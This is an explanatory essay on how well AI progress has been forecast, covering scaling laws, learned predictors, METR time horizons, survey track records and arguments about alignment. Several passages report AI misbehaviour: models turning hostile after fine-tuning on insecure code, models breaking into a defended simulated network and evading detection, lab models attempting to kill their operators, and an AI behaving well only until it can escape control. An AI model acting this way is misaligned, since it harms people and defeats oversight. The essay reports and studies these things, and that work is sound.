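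Two research groups could get different results even with the same benchmark and the same training text. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one group's scores followed a clean trend while the other's rose and fell. The groups used somewhat different models and numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only one group's results showed a trend. Lourie and colleagues attribute the lack of a trend in the other group's results to its models' narrower range of losses.

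The BoolQ case suggests that 39% may underestimate the share of tasks that have some regular relation to the loss. The figure includes only tasks that follow a straight line over the range the researchers covered, and an S-shaped curve is also regular, though hard to extend from its flat part. Lourie and colleagues relied on data from two projects and describe their result as a fact about current practice, which better methods might change. But they do show that a developer can't assume a trend exists for a new benchmark without checking, and can't safely borrow one from somebody else's set-up.

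### Learned predictors

The same three researchers then contributed to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which replaces the formula with a neural network called NeuNeu. The network is trained to predict how a language model's benchmark scores will change during the rest of its training. The study used records of 144 training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 collections of text, with scores on 66 tasks. NeuNeu's inputs are the scores from the first 20% of a new run and the probabilities that the partly trained model gives to each of 256,000 tokens, rather than only their average.

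Over the remaining 80% of each run, NeuNeu's predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points. The usual S-shaped formula, fitted separately to each task, was off by 3.56 points, even though Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss, which a real forecaster would not have. On ten well-known benchmarks, NeuNeu's errors ranged from 0.5 to 5.3 points, while guessing each task's average score from the training records gave errors of between 2.4 and 8.8. Given the start of two runs, NeuNeu also correctly predicted which would finish with the better score 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the formula.

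NeuNeu also worked on models unlike those in its training records. Some had up to 12 billion parameters, while the largest in the records had 1 billion, and one design was not a pure transformer. On these models, the formula's error was about four times what it had been on familiar ones. NeuNeu was also more accurate on 13 tasks it had never seen than the formula was after being fitted to them.

Hu and colleagues then removed parts of the input to see which mattered. About 90% of the improvement came from using a flexible network that took the earlier scores as input, and the other 10% came from the individual token probabilities. Adding the average probability, which carries much the same information as the average loss, gave no benefit. So the average loss, which scaling laws predict well, added nothing useful to a forecast that already used the earlier scores.

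If a learned predictor beats a formula, training has more regularity than the formula captures. Many of the curves that Lourie and colleagues called irregular may still be predictable, though not with a straight line. This counts against (d), the claim that predictions about AI are unreliable because the field has no theory. But it does little to refute (c), because a network with 19.5 million parameters is not a law that a person could use to work out a prediction. A chemist could check Mendeleev's predicted atomic weight of 72 for germanium by hand and see which neighbouring elements it depended on. Nobody can yet do the same for one of NeuNeu's forecasts, although Hu and colleagues hope that studying the network will lead to better formulas.

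It is also harder to say where a learned predictor will fail. NeuNeu gives a range with each forecast, and 77.6% of results fell within ranges meant to contain 80%, which is a good sign. Hu and colleagues measured this on multiple-choice tasks, and they warn that tasks where the model has to write its answer may behave differently. Like Khatri's forecasts of reinforcement learning, NeuNeu also starts from a run already under way. If an ability doesn't show in the first fifth of training, the early scores give NeuNeu little basis for a forecast.

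### Giving small models a hint

*Hinted Scaling Laws* describes a way to get useful scores from models that would otherwise score close to zero. The researchers make each problem easier by showing the model part of a worked solution, or by letting a stronger model that has seen the solution influence each word. They vary the size of the hint, *H*, and fit one curve to the results for all models and hints:

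score = *S*(*a* × log *C* + *b* × *H* + *c*)

*S* is an S-shaped curve, and the full version also has an adjustable floor and ceiling. The formula treats a hint as a substitute for compute. If a small model with a large hint scores as well as a bigger model with a small hint, the researchers can work out how much compute the extra hint replaces. They then set *H* to 0 to predict how a much larger model will do without a hint.

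They tried this on Delphi, the family of models that Marin had used to forecast loss. The largest Delphi model solves 25.9% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The hinted curve, fitted to models with at most a thousandth of its compute, predicted this score to within 3 points. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Across five families of models and three mathematics and general reasoning tests, hints cut the typical error from 21 points to 4.3. In the worst case, an ordinary curve fitted to two small models predicted a score near 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

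These forecasts are less impressive than Marin's in one respect, because the researchers already had the large models' scores, though they left them out of the fit. The method also needed several training runs at most sizes. With only one run at each size, the average error on Delphi rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The method also requires problems with known solutions, which become harder to find as models improve. The researchers suggest that for a longer task, such as breaking into a computer network, the hint could be the first part of a successful attempt, but they have not tested this.

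### The network that no model was expected to break into

Such a forecast would have been useful to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. Earlier networks of this kind included a deliberate weak route for models to find, but this one did not. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, broke in on every run that finished.

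There were 11 such runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in all 12 of its own, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's test on a small, weakly defended network only in April, so the speed of progress from that test to this one surprised the people who design them.

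The test conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result is therefore limited evidence about attacks on real companies. The conditions matter less for the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, provided that it faced the same network.

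Chance is also an unlikely explanation. A model with a 75% success rate would succeed 11 times in a row only about 4% of the time, so GPT-6 Astra's true rate is probably higher than 75%. But GPT-5.6 Sol's true rate may not have been zero, since a model with a 20% success rate would still fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time.

All-or-nothing scoring may explain much of the jump, because a moderate improvement on individual steps could have produced a very large improvement on the whole task. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares the same two models on narrower tasks and reports smaller differences. Average success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks, from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting software weaknesses, and from 51% to 52% in avoiding detection. If an attack needed twenty successful steps in a row, a model with a success rate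 of 85% per step would complete it 4% of the time, and one with a rate of 99% would complete it 82% of the time.

That can't be the full explanation, however. The institute reported that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior it had not seen on its earlier networks. The narrower tests would also have been a poor basis for a forecast. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, and someone who read only that might have expected Zero Energy to withstand an attack.

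### An unexpected effect of training on insecure code

People who forecast a benchmark score already know what they want to measure, but Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found a change in behaviour that few people would have thought to test for. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and receives code with a security flaw that the answer doesn't mention. All the examples were about programming.

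The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions. "Emergent" here describes behaviour that appeared after narrow training, whereas Wei and colleagues used it for abilities that appear in larger models.

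For comparison, another model was trained on examples with the same insecure code, but in these the user requested the code for a computer security class. That model did not turn hostile, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the effect. The effect seems to depend on the assistant appearing to deceive the user. It was also much weaker in some models than in others.

After an experiment, people often feel that they could have predicted the result, so Betley and colleagues surveyed other researchers before publishing. They listed possible findings, some real and some invented, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real findings as highly surprising. The survey was informal, but it is better evidence than anyone's memory of what they expected.

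They could not have predicted this from the loss either. The loss measured how well the model reproduced the insecure code, and it could have fallen exactly as predicted while the model's answers to other questions changed. Scaling laws, NeuNeu and hinted forecasts all require scores on an existing test, and before this experiment nobody had a reason to test whether a coding model would say it wanted to enslave humanity.

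## How good have forecasts of AI progress been?

A forecast can't be scored if it concerns an effect that nobody thought to test for. Forecasts of the whole field's pace are easier to judge because many give a number and a date. Enough of those dates have passed to test (d), the claim that predictions about AI are unreliable. Since 2021, most forecasters have expected slower progress than occurred, and their largest errors were about progress in mathematics.

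### Mathematics problems, 2021 to 2025

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, organised a contest with cash prizes for predicting benchmark scores. One of the benchmarks was MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. At the end of that month Google announced Minerva, a language model with extra training on scientific text, which scored 50.3%. The forecasters had not expected that level until 2025.

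Forecasters had little evidence to work from. Minerva worked through each problem step by step, and Wei and colleagues found that this method helped only in very large models, so tests on smaller ones gave hardly any indication of how much it would help.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise in 2022, in which 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 questions whose answers are now known. The table gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what later happened on four AI questions.

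| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so it is fairer to count one large mistake than four.

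The forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so their underestimates of AI progress weren't simply caution about new technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

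### Why simple rules did as well as people

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend.

The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Suppose the penalty for a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives a 10% chance to each of ten disasters, none of which happens, gets a total penalty of 0.1. A rule that always predicts no change gets 0, although the person's probabilities may have been sensible.

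The result means that expert judgement improved on simple extrapolation less than one might hope. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts helped a good deal, but there was still no evidence that the median beat the extended trend. The result doesn't mean that extending a trend line would have predicted the Olympiad gold, because it pools AI questions with questions about nuclear weapons and the price of hydrogen. On the AI questions, a forecast of no change would have failed badly.

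The institute also checked whether people's accuracy on these questions correlated with their views on long-term risks, such as human extinction. All the correlations were close to zero, so nobody can yet use this record to decide whose forecasts for 2100 to believe.

### A survey of people who follow AI closely

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers around the start of 2025 to forecast the year ahead. Most of the 421 respondents came through its newsletter and its posts on X. Nearly three quarters reported some professional or academic experience of AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI published an analysis of the forecasts, which gives these medians and outcomes. For three benchmarks, the starting value includes results from OpenAI's o3 model, which was announced while the survey was open.

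| Measure | Start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
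| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

This is a much better record than the 2022 one, at least for benchmarks. The respondents were looking only a year ahead, and they had recent scores to extrapolate from. They also gave ranges meant to contain the true value 80% of the time, and the share that contained it was between 70% and 87% on each of the five benchmarks.

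The combined FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, but only because the errors of two groups offset each other. The median forecast from people who answered before o3's release was around 30% too low, and the median from those who answered afterwards was around 10% too high.

When forecasting Cybench scores, some respondents said only that the benchmark looked hard, and they did not extrapolate from the existing trend. Many also expected companies not to report high scores, since a model that is good at hacking attracts unwelcome attention.

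Extrapolating past growth led many respondents to underestimate revenue. They assumed it would keep growing two to three times a year, but it grew about 4.8 times. The starting figure was also out of date, though even tripling the true figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, gives only $19.2 billion. Only 58% of the 80% ranges for revenue contained the answer. The median respondent overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to call it the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

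Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks no more accurately than the others. The AI Digest has since run a survey about 2026, which nobody can fully score until the year ends.

### Forecasts that 2026 has already overtaken

Other forecasts for 2026 have already proved wrong, most of them because they predicted too little progress. Benjamin Todd, a writer who had argued that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, joined a forecasting panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that he predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel predicted. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90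 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

Todd gives two reasons for his own misses. Progress had sped up in 2024 and he didn't know if that would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. A benchmark score that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled, and at that stage it may well double again. Someone who adds two points each time predicts 10% after three more steps, while someone who doubles predicts 32%. (The doubling has to stop well before 100%, so this works only near the bottom of the scale.)

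AI researchers did worse. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 of them, all published at leading conferences, answered a similar question. Their median date for AI solving an important open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems appeared in September 2026, and that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

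Surveys of this kind have been unstable as well as slow. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers' median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years closer between two surveys a year apart, to 2047. The median date for fully automating labour was 2116. Putting the technology to use takes longer than inventing it, but that seems unlikely to explain a 69-year gap.

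Company leaders have tended to err the other way. Todd finds them only slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen. The record looks worse in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger. Four of its five settled predictions gave dates that were too early, including one by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. But the site collects what it calls "the loudest public predictions", which are probably bolder than most.

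*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025 in which AI reaches superintelligence within about two years, was also too fast, but by less than its critics expected. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's writers, estimated that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. Revenue was higher than predicted. By Todd's figures, the scenario gave the largest AI company annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

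In November the same group was surprised again, this time by an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI was helping with the research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) called this "very unexpected" and moved the group's forecasts for an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers to 2027. It is too early to check those forecasts. METR's estimate is also rough, and METR would not be surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times.

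Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made predictions in January 2026 that show how uneven the errors are. She chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, and in August she scored her predictions on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). She had given AI about an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and several systems solved every problem. She had given it about a 20% chance of producing a paper fit for a top mathematics journal, a milestone she now considers "beaten in spirit". But no AI had organised a wedding for 100 guests, and she was unsure about a child's birthday party. Overall, she judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had expected, with mathematics furthest ahead.

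### METR's time horizon

Cotra also made a forecast in hours, a unit that METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks several times. It fits a curve that in simple form is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*s*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *s* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. If *h* is 2 hours and *s* is 1, the model completes 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes.

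The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Even among tasks at a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and it always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length and always failed on another third.

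The horizon has grown exponentially, but the rate has changed. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. A forecaster could have extrapolated any of these three rates twelve months ahead.

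| Doubling time | Horizon twelve months later |
|---|---|
| 210 days (historical) | 17 hours |
| 185 days (2024) | 20 hours |
| 135 days (2025) | 33 hours |

Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026 and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Weeks later, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative.

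METR changed its tasks in November 2026, adding some that would take people far longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the forecast based on the 2025 rate came closest, and the one based on the historical rate was too low by more than half. This check is rough because the tasks have changed.

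A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, had already calculated that rate and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of the compute. There was no sign of a slowdown by November.

### How far to trust the hours

The individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and few were left. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". METR later warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. With so few hard tasks, small choices in the analysis also matter more. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its method that had inflated the horizons of recent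 models proportionally more than those of older ones. The correction cut some horizons by up to 20%.

The human times are uncertain too. Some people failed the tasks, and METR had to estimate the times for tasks that nobody finished. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty in the calculation. If the human times were all off in the same direction, by as much as one person differs from another, the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This makes sense, because doubling every human time would double every horizon and leave the number of months between doublings the same. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

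Doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a fairly small improvement, while the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, took a much larger one.

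### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Models often reach the ceiling of leading benchmarks within two years, as Sarma and colleagues note, so no single benchmark can track progress for long. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale. It estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty at the same time, so the scores of a model from 2023 and one from 2026 can be compared even if they were tested on few of the same benchmarks.

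The best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 Epoch's newsletter reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. At the usual rate, a five-point gain would take more than four months. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the new record within days, so the jump was not peculiar to one company's model, but two results are too few to show that the trend has become steeper.

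Epoch AI had earlier looked for acceleration in several measures and found it in three, which mostly covered programming and mathematics. Both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers, and Epoch warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up. A single overall score hides such differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down an earlier estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering.

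The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a more basic objection. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but nobody has shown that one point on a scale of AI ability is the same amount of improvement anywhere on the scale. Without equal units, "AI progress is accelerating" may be true on one scale and false on another.

### Scores and ordinary work

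A forecaster can predict every benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about how useful AI will be to people. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of its index, on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

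Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trends with data from inside AI companies. Forecasters had estimated 80% horizons from models' scores on Epoch's index. Those estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon Naam calculated for real research tasks at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as the one he calculated for Google.

Some gap is expected, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and its human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than staff who know it well. METR says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a day of someone's job. A constant gap also wouldn't change the trend. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the projections did. This evidence covers only four months at one company, but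 it concerns the work forecasters most want to know about.

### An audit of the evidence

Fabricio Costa, who works in industry and not at the institutes that produce most of these measurements, set out in 2026 to build his own forecast but concluded that the public evidence could not support it. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) explains why, using records of 62 AI systems up to August.

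He had wanted to relate ability to training compute, but only seven of the 62 systems in his sample had both a METR horizon and a compute estimate. Forty-three had a compute estimate and 26 had a horizon. All 35 systems that anyone can download had compute estimates, but METR had measured none of them. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. Because the gaps are not random, a curve fitted to the seven systems would be a poor guide to the newest models.

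Costa also examined what happens when a benchmark changes. METR had replaced its first set of tasks in January 2026, and seven systems had results on both. On average, one doubling of the horizon on the old tasks corresponded to 1.206 doublings on the new ones. A model whose horizon was four times another's on the old tasks would therefore have one about

2^(2 × 1.206) = 5.3

times as long on the new. Anyone who joined old scores to new ones would see progress speed up, even if the models had improved at a steady rate. With only seven systems the estimate is rough, and its 95% interval, from 1.021 to 1.390, barely excludes no distortion at all. Costa calculates that METR would need about 31 systems measured on both sets to detect a distortion of 10% reliably.

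He also found that the evidence comes from very few places. METR produced 52 of the 71 numerical results in his record, or 73%. Costa does not blame METR, whose openness about its methods made his audit possible. But a flaw in METR's tasks would affect all 52 results, so they can't confirm one another as measurements by separate groups would. Costa chose his sample by hand, and the percentages might differ in another sample. A wider search still would not reveal compute figures that companies have never published.

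Costa still thinks forecasting is possible. He wants forecasters to specify the version of the benchmark, the tools and compute the model may use, and how they will score the forecast if the benchmark changes. Cotra's 24-hour prediction shows why forecasters need to plan for such changes. She made it two weeks before METR replaced its first set of tasks, and by the end of the year METR was testing the best models on a third set.

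## What follows from the lack of a theory?

Without a theory of deep learning, forecasters have predicted some things about AI well and others badly. Some people conclude from the lack of a theory that nobody can predict AI at all, others that progress must stop or that it will continue, and others that a sufficiently advanced AI would kill everyone. Each conclusion requires a further premise, and people who agree that the theory is missing often disagree about that premise.

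### Eclipse forecasts from records alone

Claim (d), that predictions about AI are unreliable because the field has no theory, assumes that good predictions depend on a theory. But Babylonian astronomers predicted lunar eclipses without one. They began keeping regular records of eclipses in the eighth century BC, and in time they noticed that lunar eclipses recur after 223 lunar months, or about 18 years and 11 days. They used this cycle to list the months in which an eclipse was possible. The cycle still works today, with total lunar eclipses on 3 March 2007 and 14 March 2025, and the next in the sequence due on 25 March 2043.

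The cycle exists because two periods are almost equal. A lunar eclipse requires a full moon close to a point where the Moon's path crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit. It takes 6,585.32 days for 223 full moons to pass, and 6,585.36 days for the Moon to return to the same crossing point 242 times. The surviving Babylonian tablets contain no such explanation, and the astronomers did not need one to predict eclipses. The mismatch of about 50 minutes adds up over repeated cycles, so each sequence of eclipses ends after roughly 1,300 years. An observer could find some sign of this in the records beforehand, because the eclipses become partial and then too faint to notice.

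The tables were much less useful for solar eclipses, which are visible from only part of the Earth. The Babylonians could tell when a solar eclipse was possible, but not whether it would be visible from Babylon. In 1715 Edmond Halley used Newton's theory of gravity to map the path of the Moon's shadow across England in advance, and was off by only about 20 miles.

The Babylonians also had the advantage over AI forecasters of having centuries of records and predicting something they couldn't affect, the Moon. The most similar task in AI is predicting the final loss of a familiar training recipe, because the developers keep the recipe fixed. Predicting the best model of 2028 is much harder, since companies will change their methods, spending and probably the benchmarks before then.

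### Will progress stop, or continue?

Understanding a method is neither necessary nor sufficient for improving it. Dreyfus expected AI to stall even though the programs he examined were easy to understand. Nguyen finds the same pattern across the history of AI. Researchers could trace exactly what hand-written programs did, but those programs worked badly outside carefully restricted settings. Deep learning has advanced quickly although its workings are obscure.

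Nguyen attributes much of the speed of progress to benchmarks, which let researchers work directly on raising a score. Doctors can't improve treatments this way, for practical and ethical reasons. Some methods also keep improving with more data and compute, which reduces the need for new ideas.

Trial and error works as long as there is something left to find and people can run enough trials. If 2% of experiments lead to a useful improvement, a team that runs 100 of them has an 87% chance of finding at least one. If the easy improvements run out and the rate falls to 0.2%, the chance falls to 18%, and the team needs about 1,000 experiments to bring it back to 87%. For alchemists trying to make gold by chemical means, the rate was zero, so they would have failed however many experiments they ran.

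Anyone who predicts a stall therefore has to argue that useful ideas are becoming rarer faster than researchers can add experiments. Predicting steady progress requires arguing the opposite, and also that funding will last. OpenAI's spending on compute is due to triple in 2026, and if it kept tripling every year, it would reach $1.35 trillion in 2029.

### Three scores and three forecasts

A more reasonable conclusion is that, without a theory, nobody knows when a trend will break. Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 10% in the first year, 20% in the second and 40% in the third. One forecaster could expect the score to rise in a straight line, adding another 20 points to reach 60%, while another could expect exponential growth and predict that it will double again to 80%.

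A third forecaster might expect a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and flattens out as it approaches 100%. On this curve the odds, meaning the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, grow by a constant factor. The odds for the three scores are 0.11, 0.25 and 0.67. The last increase was by a factor of 2.67, so the next odds would be

0.67 × 2.67 = 1.78

which corresponds to a score of 64%.

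| Forecast | Fourth year | Fifth year |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line: add 20 points each time | 60% | 80% |
| Logistic: multiply the odds by 2.67 | 64% | 83% |
| Exponential: double the score | 80% | 160% |

Only the exponential curve fits all three past scores exactly. The scores rose by 10 points and then by 20, so they don't lie on a straight line. The odds grew by a factor of 2.25 and then 2.67, so their growth wasn't constant either. However, the exponential curve forecasts an impossible score of 160%, so a good fit to past scores is weak evidence of how far a curve will hold.

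The fourth score would not settle the matter either. If the benchmark has 100 questions, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points. That is enough to rule out 80% but not to choose between 60% and 64%. Reducing the margin to 4 points would take nearly 600 questions.

In this example the score can't pass 100%, so a forecaster can see without a theory that the doubling must soon end. METR's time horizon has no such ceiling, and nobody has worked out a limit for it as Carnot did for heat engines. But not knowing when a trend will break isn't a reason to expect it to slow down. The time horizon's growth has in fact sped up, which people who expect a stall would not have predicted.

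Having a theory doesn't fully solve this problem. In a 2023 post, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, gave the example of Newton's mechanics. The theory was simple and very accurate, but it would fail badly for a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. At the speed of a satellite in low orbit, about 8 kilometres a second, Newton's formula for the energy of motion is wrong by less than one part in a billion. At half the speed of light, the true energy is 24% higher than the formula gives. Before Einstein, physicists had only small hints that anything was wrong, such as a discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury.

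### Trial and error when one failure is fatal

Soares wanted to show that scientific theories often fail the first time people rely on them in new conditions. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Yudkowsky developed this into a case against building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of thinking. The book's eleventh chapter is called *An Alchemy, Not a Science*.

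They accept that companies can make AI more capable by trial and error, since a company that loses money on a failed training run can try again. They argue that alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend, is different. While an AI is too weak to kill everyone, developers can test it and correct their mistakes. Once it could succeed, it must never try, because nobody would survive to learn from the mistake. They describe this as a gap between before and after. Developers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it "on the first try". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) quote and dispute the passage describing this gap in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

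Passing the earlier tests may not be enough, because an AI on the far side of the gap has options it never had in testing. Soares's post compares this to choosing a dictator. A country might first let a man called Bob play dictator in his home town and watch whether he abuses his position. But the townspeople can still beat him up or remove him, so his good behaviour there is poor evidence of what he will do once he commands an army. With a good enough theory of Bob's mind, someone could predict what he would do with the army, but the prediction would rest entirely on the theory.

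Developers could also watch for warning signs. In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares reply with the example of OceanGate, a company that took paying customers down to the wreck of the Titanic. OceanGate fitted the carbon-fibre hull of its submersible, Titan, with sensors to detect damage. In January 2018 its director of marine operations, David Lochridge, warned that repeated dives could weaken the hull and that monitoring would not be enough, since the hull could fail within milliseconds. OceanGate fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. The company made several more dives before Titan imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

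The sensors had detected the damage, but nobody at OceanGate recognised it as an emergency. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI developers are in a worse position. Outside engineers knew enough about hulls to suspect the cause of the failure in advance and confirm it afterwards, but nobody knows that much about AI. For example, some models have tried to kill their operators in laboratory scenarios, and researchers can't tell whether the models were playing a role or planning. OceanGate could also have lowered an empty hull repeatedly until it broke, but nobody can safely run the equivalent test on a superintelligence.

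### How far the comparison with alchemy goes

AI companies have several plans for alignment, but that is less reassuring if the plans are likely to fail for the same reason. Six plans that each had a 20% chance of working would give a 74% chance of at least one success, but only if their failures were independent. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alchemists in the year 1100 could have offered half a dozen plans for making gold, and all of them would have failed. Those failures would not have been independent, because the alchemists lacked knowledge that every plan needed.

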